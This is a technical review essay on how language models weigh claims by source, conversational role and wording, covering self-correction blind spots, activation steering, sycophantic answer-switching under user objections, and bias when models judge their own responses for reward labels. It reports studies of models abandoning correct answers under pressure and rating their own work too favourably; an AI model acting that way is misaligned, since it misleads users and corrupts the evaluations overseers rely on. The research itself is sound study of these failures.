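It is slightly misleading to say that a bare assertion such as "Tin melts before lead" has "no speaker", because whoever writes it vouches for it. A writer who reports that "Marta said that tin melts before lead" vouches only for Marta having said so, and can add "but I doubt it" without contradiction. Linguists call this vouching speaker commitment or factuality, which *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) defines as the extent to which an author presents an event as factual.

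The source of the bare assertion is therefore whoever wrote the prompt. A model that gives more weight to the writer than to an anonymous "Person 1" would behave as four of Hu and Qu's six models did. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a wrong answer presented as part of a corrupted log overturned 67.7% of correct answers, the same share as the bare assertion.

Grammar determines what the writer vouches for, but readers infer more. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts, in *The Pragmatic Complexity of Veridicality Assessment*, give the example of a newspaper that writes "United Widget said that its profits were up in the fourth quarter". Readers have to decide how far to trust a company about its own profits, and they can be quite trusting. In an example from *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Iraqi authorities "announced" that they had broken up three terrorist cells,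 and annotators gave the event a factuality of 2.6. An event that an author plainly asserted got 3.0, and one that "may have" happened got 1.4.

Language models also react to such differences. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave models false facts in 19 forms and checked whether the models then accepted them. Across 16 models, appeals to an authority were more persuasive than average and belief reports ("My brother believes the capital of France is London") were less so. Neither hearsay ("I've heard that") nor the plain statement differed significantly from the average. But models have trouble explicitly identifying who is committed to which claim, and Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, found that LLMs did particularly badly when a text reported somebody else's belief.

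### The same sentence as fact and as hearsay

Jhang's study puts numbers on the difference between a fact and a report. Each scene, taken from an image caption, came with one sentence that made a hypothesis more likely and one that made it less likely. In separate calls, the model read each sentence as a fact or after "Someone said that". Jhang's measure of movement is half the difference between the two resulting probabilities:

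movement = ½ × (probability after the strengthening sentence − probability after the weakening sentence)

The initial probability cancels out. The table shows seven of the 15 set-ups. Its last column is from a separate comparison, in which Jhang asked for the probability differently.

| Model | Movement, sentence given as fact (points) | Change when given as hearsay | Change when asked for five estimates |
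|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | −5.4 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | −3.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | −8.9 | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | −2.0 | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | −4.8 | −13.7 |

In these set-ups, a sentence presented as hearsay produced 5% to 31% less movement than the same sentence stated as fact. Some discount for an anonymous source is sensible, but nobody has collected probability estimates from people for these scenes, so there is no standard for how large the discount should be.

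The models discounted hearsay, and it also raised the share of sentences that moved the probability in the wrong direction, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang suggests that "someone said" can imply doubt, since people often use it for things they don't quite believe.

One scene shows two college football players during a game, and the extra sentence says that the players are all 10 years old. When this was stated as fact, Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0%. When it was presented as hearsay, the model raised the probability to 100%. Dismissing such an absurd rumour is good reasoning, but doing so should leave the probability near 80%.

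A single correction for hearsay would not suit every model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay mostly weakened the sentences that lowered the probability, shrinking their effect from 24.7 to 16.5 points. For OLMo, hearsay weakened only the sentences that raised the probability, shrinking their effect from 14.4 to 4.7 points.

### One estimate or five

The last column of the table compares two ways of asking for a probability. Normally the model gave one number. In the alternative, it gave five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted mean. This reduced the share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) from 42% to 5% for OLMo and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

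It also made the two small local models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo, much less responsive to new information. For them, the answer format mattered about three or four times as much as whether the sentence was fact or hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the format mattered less than that distinction.

The same five estimates can give different results depending on how they are reduced to one number. With gpt-oss-120b, the estimate with the highest weight moved 1.7 points more than the single number, while the unweighted average of all five moved 5.9 points less. Developers make a similar choice when they turn a judge's possible ratings into one reward. Lee and colleagues used a probability-weighted average.

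The answer format may also change the gap between fact and hearsay. In a small test with 30 scenes, Jhang measured how reliably two older models' probabilities distinguished strengthening from weakening sentences. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.91 for facts and 0.82 for hearsay when it gave one number. Writing a few sentences of reasoning first raised these scores to 0.94 and 0.90. But reasoning did not narrow the gap for GPT-4o-mini, and asking for five weighted estimates widened it for both models.

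### When a different answer is correct

When a model can't tell whether a claim is true, Bayes' rule says how much the source should count as evidence:

odds after the report = odds before × P(source makes the claim if it is true) / P(source makes the claim if it is false)

The last ratio is high for a careful expert, but it is 1 for someone who would make the claim whether or not it was true, so that person's report should change nothing. A copy of a report adds no new evidence, yet *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a less credible source's claim can reverse a model's preference for a more credible source.

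The rule also gives a rough idea of how excessive the changes in Hu and Qu's experiment were. In the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the correct option started with an average probability of 90% and the asserted one with 6%. The asserted option ended at about 85%. That increase would be justified only if the six lines were at least 85 times as likely to appear when the option was right as when it was wrong. This calculation uses averages and only these cases, but few anonymous sources are that reliable. Soft labels would not necessarily protect a developer either, since a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer after reading a claim that it is right.

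A different answer can also be correct because the rewording changed the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe" and three similar expressions, the models answered yes for 86% of true claims but only 48% of false ones, often because they checked whether X was true instead. Telling the models that their job was not fact-checking raised the 48% to 81%, which suggests they were able to answer the question about belief.

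How a reported claim should be rated depends on whether the reporting phrase is part of the response or was added by a template. "Some people say tin melts first" commits its author to less than "Tin melts first", so a judge can reasonably give the vaguer answer a lower score. But if an engineer's template puts "The assistant said:" before "Tin melts first", the assistant is as committed to the claim as before. The added phrase only lets the engineer avoid vouching for the claim, so lowering the response's score because of it is a bias.

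### Agreement scores with a source attached

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring labels. They asked four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) to rate, in percent, how much they agreed with 4,800 LLM-written statements on political, social and health topics. Each statement appeared once without a source and once under each of nine attributions, including "a person", people of three nationalities and several LLMs.

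Most attributions changed the scores only slightly. The main exception was "a person from China", which lowered DeepSeek's agreement, compared with no source, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, so it was judging whether the speaker ought to hold the view instead of judging the statement.

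Average agreement was already above 90% without a source, so an attribution had little room to raise it. The small average shifts therefore offer limited reassurance, because these scores would hardly change even if an attribution made a judge too generous.

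## The same error in the model's own turn or in a user's message

In the attribution experiments, a few words in the prompt, such as "Speaker 2" or "someone said", identified the source of a claim. A chat template marks the source with role tokens instead. Two studies put identically worded mistakes under different roles, and most models corrected them far more often when they appeared outside the model's own turn. Both studies count corrections, not ratings. They matter for training because some developers have a model label its own responses, which can appear either in the model's own earlier turn or in a user's message.

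### One wrong answer in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models a question and a wrong answer. The wrong answer was either in the user's message, after the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." When that sentence was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without adding anything. When it was in the user's message, the model replied that it was not correct and that the answer is 2.

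Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in own turn) / P(correct | error in user's message)

P(correct) is the share of questions on which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers on 80 of 100 questions when the error is in the user's message, but on only 20 when it is in its own turn, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Dividing by the user-message rate allows for questions the model couldn't have answered anyway. If the model never recovers from errors in the user's message, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero.

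The study uses 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths problems and 448 harder maths problems. GPT-4.1 wrote the mistakes in the grade-school solutions, while those in the harder set are real mistakes by language models. These are the averages for 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering:

| Questions | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in own turn | Correct, error in own turn followed by "Wait" |
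|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The 14 models have an average blind spot of 64.5%. Few closed models allow outsiders to write the start of a reply, but Tsui could test two and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The averages combine models with very different recovery rates. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B recovered from less than 1%.

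It also helps to look at the two recovery rates behind a blind spot, because the blind spot is a ratio and can be large when the gap between the rates is fairly small. On the harder maths problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered from 38% of the errors in the user's message and 8% of those in its own turn, a gap of 30 points and a blind spot of 79%. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 43% of those in its own turn, which is a gap almost twice as wide but a blind spot of only 57%.

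### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui planted most of these errors instead of using the tested model's own mistakes, so that a failure to correct an error would not simply mean that the question was too hard. But a model that labels its own responses has to deal with its own mistakes, which it tends to make on questions it finds hard.

Tsui therefore also collected maths and factual errors that three small models had made and not corrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The blind-spot formula is not useful here because the selection of uncorrected errors makes the corresponding rate for the model's own turn zero by construction.

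Tsui reads these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that moving the error to another role helped. A second attempt at a failed question will sometimes succeed, and Tsui reports no comparison in which the models tried again with the error still in their own turn.

The low figures may also understate how well models can label responses. A model gets credit in this test only if it finds the right answer, but a judge can reject a response without knowing how to fix it.

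### Continuing a turn or starting a new one

The two conditions also differ in where the model starts writing. After an error in the user's message, the model opens a new turn and can solve the question from scratch, perhaps without attending to the wrong answer. After an error in its own turn, it has to continue a text that may already look finished. Ending the turn after "The answer is 3." is a natural continuation, even if the model would judge that sentence wrong when asked.

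Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from turn position, and so limits the claims to "conversational role" and makes none about authorship. The results with "Wait" suggest that position matters a lot. Adding "Wait" after the error leaves the error in the model's own turn but makes it awkward to stop there. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, and on the trivial questions the models did slightly better than when the error was in the user's message.

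A study of a different question does keep role and order apart. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested 52 models on conversations in which the user and the assistant give conflicting information about the same thing, for instance two values for the same letter. The model then has to say what the value is. The user speaks last in half of the conversations and the assistant in the other half, so a preference for the latest message cancels out. The score is

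(answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) / (answers matching either)

Most instruction-tuned models favoured the user, while base models (which have had no chat training) and reasoning models were close to neutral. In their 2025 preprint, Pan and colleagues report scores of almost +0.8 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so about 90% of the answers that matched either side matched the user. Training two small models on human preferences increased the bias, and training them on reasoning traces reduced it.

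So role itself affects at least which information a model uses. Models trust the user here and correct the user in Tsui's experiment, but the two results are compatible because an invented value for a letter can't be wrong, while 1 + 1 = 3 is an error. In both cases the user's message had more influence on what the model wrote next, whether the model used it as information or responded to it as a mistake.

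### Training data and the model's activations

Tsui attributes the blind spot to chat models having seen few examples of a writer correcting a mistake mid-reply. As evidence, Tsui counts words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in fine-tuning datasets. The median example has none in four common datasets without reasoning traces, while the medians are 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. Some of the difference is due to reasoning traces being much longer, and "However" doesn't always introduce a correction.

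A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. On the trivial questions, its recovery rate rose from 14% to 62% for errors in its own turn but fell from 80% to 68% for errors in the user's message. That fall accounts for part of the drop in the blind spot from 83% to 9%. If the rate for user messages had stayed at 80%, the blind spot would have been 22%. The improvement is still large, and almost all of the traces were about subjects other than maths.

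Reasoning models had small blind spots, some of them slightly negative. The chat template can make a large difference. Qwen3-14B's template can switch its thinking mode on or off without changing the network. When the error was in its own turn, the model answered 12% of questions correctly with thinking off and 84% with thinking on.

Tsui also looked inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, a network represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error in both conditions and averaged the differences:

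d = average of (activations with the error in the model's own turn − activations with the same error in the user's message)

The result is a direction in activation space, which Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Different question sets gave similar directions, so the direction doesn't just reflect the content of particular questions.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Tsui left the error in the model's own turn and subtracted a multiple of d from the activations at the end of the error. This moves the activations towards their values when the error is in a user's message. On the grade-school problems, Llama's recovery rate rose from 2% to 26% at a strength of 3 and to 31% at a strength of 5, compared with 65% for errors in the user's message. Qwen's rose from 19% to 31% and then 61%, compared with 90%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed almost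 nothing on these problems. At the higher strength, steering closed about half of the gap for Llama and three-fifths for Qwen.

The steering test shows that the direction influences correction in these two models. It doesn't show what the direction represents, because any difference between the two conditions can contribute to d, including whether a turn is about to end. At a strength of 5, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn and then made its correction. Tsui suggests that Llama's own output had in effect become a user message. The steering may also have signaled the end of the turn.

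"Wait" seems to work in another way. It moved the activations along this direction no further than steering at a strength of about 0.1 would, which is far too little to explain its effect.

### Repeating a claim under another role

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, researchers inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's written reasoning on a task. They kept only tasks on which the model continued without correcting the claim. In every condition, they then gave the model a new turn and asked it to check its reasoning and to name and correct any wrong intermediate result.

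In the baseline, the model got only this request. In the other conditions, a copy of the claim came just before the request, as a message from the user, as the output of a calculator tool, or as an entry in a block tagged "memory" in a system message. A fourth version put "Wait," in front of the user's copy and did no better than the plain copy. A software check confirmed that every copy matched the original byte for byte. Another language model then judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

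The researchers tested nine models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle, in 12 combinations with 30 tasks each. The table shows eight of the combinations, with changes from the baseline in percentage points.

| Model and task | Claim flagged, audit request only | Copy in user message | Copy in tool output | Copy in memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
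| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | +6.7 | 0 | +23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), arithmetic | 53.3% | −3.3 | 0 | +30.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |

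In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one condition brought a significant gain, and the best condition added between 23 and 93 points. Picking the best of four conditions exaggerates the effect somewhat. Nine combinations still had a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons.

The results for reasoning models were weaker. None of the changes for gpt-oss-20B was significant, and only the memory entry helped Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tested on a few tasks, flagged the claim every time, even without a copy. These models had less room to improve because they already flagged at least half of the errors when simply asked to check.

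No role worked best everywhere. The memory entry did best on most of the arithmetic and the user message did best on logic, while tool output had almost no effect on Llama on arithmetic. Some of the variation comes from the templates. Gemma-3 has no tool role, so its template dropped the tool message. The template also turns system messages into user messages, and accordingly Gemma flagged the claim in 97% of cases whether it appeared in the memory entry or in the plain user message.

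### A boundary, a role and the word "memory"

Unlike the original, a copy in a new message is a repetition, stands apart from the surrounding text, and has a role. The memory entry also includes a word that describes it. The researchers varied these features in a series of wrappers and additional controls, using Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic.

| How the copy appeared | Claim flagged |
|---|---|
| No copy | 16.7% |
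| Repeated in the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In square brackets, no role tag | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE:", no role tag | 36.7% |
| Inside tags named "x", no role tag | 40.0% |
| In a user message | 43.3% |
| In tool output | 43.3% |
| In a system message, nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a system message, tag "note" | 50.0% |
| In a system message, tag "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| In a system message, tag "memory" | 70.0% |

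Repeating the claim in the model's own reasoning led Qwen to flag only two more claims out of 30. The researchers tested this because every outside role in the main experiment also shows the claim a second time, which could hint at which step to check. The result makes it unlikely that repetition is the whole explanation for Qwen, but they ran this control only on that model and this type of task. For Llama on arithmetic, the tool output is a rough substitute for the control because it also repeats the claim, and it added just 3 points.

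Setting the copy apart from the text had a larger effect. Any of three plain boundaries brought the rate to between 33% and 40%. The memory entry moved the rate another 30 points, a difference that *The Self-Correction Illusion* attributes in its main text to the role tag.

The nonsense tag casts doubt on this. It has the same system role as the memory entry but did no better than the plain boundaries, so the paper's appendix attributes "the decisive share" of the effect to the word in the tag. The user message and the tool output, which have a role but no such word, beat the tags named "x" by only one task in 30. For this model on arithmetic, there is little sign that a role adds much beyond a clear boundary. The word "memory" clearly adds something, but it may need the system role to work, since the series has no memory tag outside a system message.

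This doesn't rule out a role effect in other models or on other tasks. Llama's rates on arithmetic were 60% with the user message and 3% with tool output, though both have a boundary. But the largest effect for Qwen on arithmetic depended on an ordinary English word, which matters to engineers who read the study as evidence about roles.

The researchers attribute their results to what they call addressability. In their view, the model can check the claim but can't easily treat a few words in the middle of its own reasoning as a separate thing to reject. A copy of the claim in a separate message gives the model something to refer to, as in "the memory says X; that is incorrect". Other findings fit this account. For example, warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors reduced flagging from 17% to 3%, so a general warning was no substitute for a separate copy.

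### Flagged errors and correct answers

Both models often gave the correct final answer without flagging the wrong claim, and flagging more of the claims did not clearly improve their answers. With only the audit request, Qwen flagged 17% of the wrong claims but answered 77% of the tasks correctly, so it had evidently often recalculated without mentioning the error. The memory entry raised flagging to 70% but correct answers only to 80%. With Llama, the memory entry raised flagging from 0% to 87%, while correct answers fell from 70% to 57%. None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, although with 30 tasks only a large change would have been.

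In Tsui's results, by contrast, final answers improved greatly once the error was outside the model's turn. The most likely reason for the difference is that all the models in *The Self-Correction Illusion* got a new turn and a request to check, even in the baseline. A copy under an outside role then had no measurable effect on their answers. The comparison is loose because the studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Together with the effect of "Wait", however, it suggests that much of the 64.5% comes from giving the model an occasion to reopen its answer, and less from the role itself.

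Another gap in the evidence that matters for labels is that every claim the researchers repeated was wrong, so a model that objected to every claim in a memory entry would have got a perfect score. They note that they did not measure how often models would reject a correct claim. *DialDefer* showed how misleading this omission can be, since its judges accepted more true claims and more false ones at the same time. A higher rate of flagging could likewise come from a model that finds fault with everything.

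### When a model labels its own responses

Developers who use a model's judgment of its own responses as a reward can place the response in the model's own turn or in a user's message. *LaSeR* (2025) takes the reward from the probability of one fixed token directly after the model's solution, so the label comes from inside the model's own turn. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of the policy receives the question and a proposed response and judges whether the response is correct. Here the response is presented as material to assess, much as in an ordinary judge's prompt.

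As a rough calculation, suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 300 of them wrong, and then judges them. It accepts all the correct ones and rejects wrong ones as often as Tsui's models recovered from planted errors in grade-school maths. If it judges the responses in its own turn, 26% of those it accepts are wrong, compared with 5% if it judges them in a user's message. The difference almost disappears with errors that models made themselves. Rejecting none of the wrong responses leaves 30% errors among the accepted ones, and rejecting a tenth of them leaves 28%.

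The last two figures are probably more relevant, because a policy grades its own mistakes, not GPT-4.1's. But they come from small models and from a test that required the model to give the right answer, not just reject the wrong one.

If a judge overlooks errors in its own turn, comparing two responses to the same prompt won't remove the bias, because only wrong responses get extra credit. This narrows the score gap between right and wrong responses, so training pushes the policy less strongly toward right ones. A constant bonus for everything in the judge's own turn would cancel out.

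*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on ratings. Models rated identical work more favourably in an assistant turn than in a user turn, while merely stating who had written it had little effect.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were generally worse at recognising their own responses in assistant turns than in a user's message. When models saw a single response in an assistant turn and had to decide whether it was theirs or came from an equally strong model, their accuracy was within about 5 points of chance. Models would therefore probably not notice if a developer put another model's response into their turn, and recognition may not explain why they would go easy on text there. St. Amand and colleagues also asked models which responses were of higher quality, which is close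 to a training label, but only with the responses in a user's message.

The obvious remedy is to start a new conversation and present the response as someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this for reviewing a model's work and cites Tsui's blind spot as a reason, but it doesn't measure whether the blind spot goes away. Starting a new conversation takes little effort, but it turns the response into a claim in a prompt, where the wording and the named source can change the verdict.

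The instructions around the response also matter. *The Self-Correction Illusion* inserted wrong claims into tasks that the models had solved correctly. A claim under an outside role ended up in the final answer at most 3.3% of the time, but the rate rose to 70% when Qwen2.5-72B was told to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it. Judge prompts that supply a reference answer often contain a similar instruction, so a mistake in the reference could pass into the labels.

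Neither correction study tested a reward model. A reward model also sees responses in the assistant turn, but it has learned to score them there and doesn't have to continue the text, so a chat model's tendency to continue its text without correcting it may not carry over. *LaSeR* also trains the model to verify its solutions through the token that the method reads, which may reduce the problem. The risk is probably greatest for an ordinary chat model that has had no such training and gives its verdict without reasoning first.

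## An objection raised in conversation or two answers compared side by side

After a model answers a question, a user can raise a competing answer as an objection in the next turn, or a developer can put both answers into one prompt and ask the model which is correct. Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that, on average, models switched to the competing answer in 56% of cases when a user raised it and in 44% when they compared the two side by side. A newer medical study found a smaller difference in the opposite direction, and its model mostly kept its own wrong answers in both formats.

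Both studies measured whether models changed their answers, not how they label training data. But choosing between two answers in one prompt is very close to pairwise rating, so comparing the two settings shows how well a model's behaviour in a conversation predicts its decisions as a judge.

### How Kim and Khashabi set up the disagreements

Kim and Khashabi took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered them with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then paired each model's responses with responses in which another model chose a different option. If the first answer was wrong, the second was always correct. They aimed for an even split between right and wrong first answers, which left roughly 330 to 590 pairs per model.

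In the conversation, the model's response was in its own turn and the user's next message contained the rival's full reasoning. In the side-by-side prompt, the same two texts appeared as "First Response" and "Second Response", with no hint of who wrote them. The measure of persuasion is

F = 100 × P(final answer = rival answer)

Kim and Khashabi also calculate F separately for pairs in which the first answer was correct (F_c) and pairs in which it was incorrect (F_i). F_c therefore measures switches to a wrong answer, and F_i measures switches to the right one.

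| Model | Switched to a wrong answer (F_c), conversation → side by side | Switched to the right answer (F_i), conversation → side by side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% → 22.3% | 45.6% → 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% → 13.4% | 49.0% → 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% → 16.3% | 48.1% → 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% → 56.1% | 80.3% → 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% → 35.7% | 46.6% → 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% → 43.4% | 91.6% → 69.7% |
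| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% → 25.7% | 80.6% → 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% → 35.5% | 89.1% → 71.3% |
| Average | 45.2% → 31.1% | 66.4% → 55.7% |

About 40% of switches in conversation were to a wrong answer, compared with 36% when the two answers were shown side by side. Much of the difference in how often models switched comes from the three Llama models, which switched 24 to 30 percentage points more often in conversation. The other five switched an average of 4 points more often in conversation, though GPT-4o mini switched more often when judging the answers side by side.

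The conversation made models more willing to accept right and wrong rivals alike, so accuracy changed little. With an even split of right and wrong first answers,

accuracy afterwards ≈ 50 + ½ × (F_i − F_c)

which gives 61% for the conversation and 62% for the side-by-side prompt. Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern in *DialDefer*.

The comparison is also flawed because the side-by-side prompt includes an instruction to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, while the user in the conversation asks only for a letter. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore come from the chance to think.

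### The wording of the objection

Kim and Khashabi tried five other objections, and the wording turned out to matter more than the choice between conversation and comparison.

| What the user's message contained | Switched to a wrong answer | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| The same reasoning with half the sentences cut | 34.3% | 51.9% |
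| Only the rival's answer, as "Answer: C" | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A short remark on where the two arguments diverge | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

"Answer: C" and "The answer should be C." give the same information and no reasons, but models switched answers 24% of the time after the first and 85% of the time after the second. The formal messages, in the first three rows, also include a request to take the model's earlier analysis into account. "The answer should be C" lacks this request, and a model could take it as an instruction. Final accuracy was between 58% and 61% with all six messages.

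Adding reasons made the formal objections more effective, but making an argument longer may not help much. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers with arguments of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. On average, the models abandoned between 47% and 50% of their answers at every length, although two small Qwen models abandoned noticeably more when the arguments were longest.

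Newer models also differ in which objections change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models on moral questions and subtracted the changes that occurred without any objection. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38 points when a user mildly asserted the opposite verdict, but by 5 when the user only questioned its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22, and Claude Opus 5 did not shift. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a single score for how easily a model changes its answer under objection would be misleading.

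### Wrong answers with an AI label

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, used 308 medical questions with five options each. Judging by the case counts, the relevant tests appear to use GPT-4o. The model first answered 216 questions correctly and 92 incorrectly. For the 92 errors, the competing answer was correct and came from a physician.

| How GPT-4o met the physician's correct answer | Wrong answers corrected |
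|---|---|
| The physician objected in the next turn, without giving reasons | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o adjudicated between an AI and a physician | 27.2% |
| Same two answers, with the AI's as Answer A | 29.3% |
| Same two answers, with the AI's as Answer B | 31.5% |
| Same two answers, no source labels | 34.8% |

GPT-4o kept the wrong answer labelled as the AI's in 70.7% of trials when it came first and 68.5% when it came second, so position doesn't explain why GPT-4o kept it. Reframing the objection as a third-party dispute raised corrections from 18 cases to 25, but the difference was not statistically significant. When GPT-4o started with a correct answer and the physician was wrong, it switched in 1.2% of trials in conversation and 1.7% when acting as an adjudicator.

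Zhu and colleagues interpret these results as a preference for the model's own prior judgment. That is fair if it means that GPT-4o still judged its answer correct, but the AI label seems to have had little effect. Without any labels, GPT-4o still failed to correct 65% of its errors. It had just got these questions wrong, and a model that works through the same question again will often repeat its mistake.

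A formula from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, helps to separate the two effects. They studied debates in which a model sees its own earlier answer and a different one from a peer, then answers again:

share adopting the peer's answer − share keeping its own = effect of beliefs + effect of labels

Removing the labels leaves only the effect of beliefs. Assuming GPT-4o always chose one of the two answers, the left side in Zhu and colleagues' test averages about −39 points with labels and −30 without them. The label would then account for about 9 points and GPT-4o's existing belief for the other 30.

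In the debates, the labels usually had the opposite effect, pushing models towards the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Nikeghbal and colleagues, however, found that a counterargument overturned 7 points more correct answers when they told the model that it had written the argument itself. An ownership label can change an answer, but the direction of the change depends on the task and on which text carries the label.

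### Why both results can hold

The two main studies changed different things.

| Comparison | Objection from a user | Ownership cue | Position | Reasons for the rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Khashabi: conversation or side by side | Varied | Varied: model's own turn or no label | Own answer apparently first in both | Full reasoning in both |
| Zhu and colleagues: objection or adjudication | Varied | Varied: model's own turn or AI label | No swap reported | None in either |
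| Zhu and colleagues: answers swapped | Absent | AI label in both | Varied | None in either |
| Zhu and colleagues: labels removed | Absent | Varied: AI label or no label | No order reported | None in either |

Kim and Khashabi's result concerns user objections that come with a full argument, while the 70% in the medical study comes from a test with no objection or argument. Explanations made a large difference in the medical study too. When the physician's objection included a valid explanation, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its errors, compared with 19.6% without one. But a fabricated explanation for a wrong answer led it to change 31.2% of its correct answers, up from 1.2%.

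The studies also agree more than their main findings suggest. GPT-4o mini was the exception in Kim and Khashabi's study, correcting 8 points more of its errors as a judge than in conversation, and GPT-4o also corrected 8 points more as an adjudicator. This pattern may be a trait of these two related models.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same model can be both stubborn and too quick to yield. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then got contrary advice, supposedly from another LLM. It changed its answer in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 39% when that answer was visible in its own turn. Yet the advice lowered its confidence at least twice as much as Bayes' rule would justify, even after the researchers allowed for the effect of seeing its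 own answer. Both tendencies are present in a conversation, and which is stronger depends on the model and the objection.

Hiding the verdict from the user would probably not remove the pressure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a user's false belief shifted models' answers about as much when the models expected only a private grader to see them as when they expected the user to.

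### From a concession to a label

If a developer took a model's concession to a user as a sign that the user's answer was better, the resulting labels for Llama-3.3-70B would often differ from those of a side-by-side comparison. Among the pairs in which the model's first answer was correct, it accepted the wrong rival answer 80% of the time when a user raised it in conversation and 43% of the time when judging the two answers side by side, so the two verdicts differed in at least 37% of those pairs.

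The two formats can also produce different verdicts on individual cases even when their averages are similar. GPT-4o corrected 18 of its 92 errors after an objection and 25 as an adjudicator, but the reported test statistic implies that it corrected only 11 of the same errors both times and that the outcomes differed in 21 cases. Some of these differences could be random, since Zhu and colleagues don't report running the same prompt twice.

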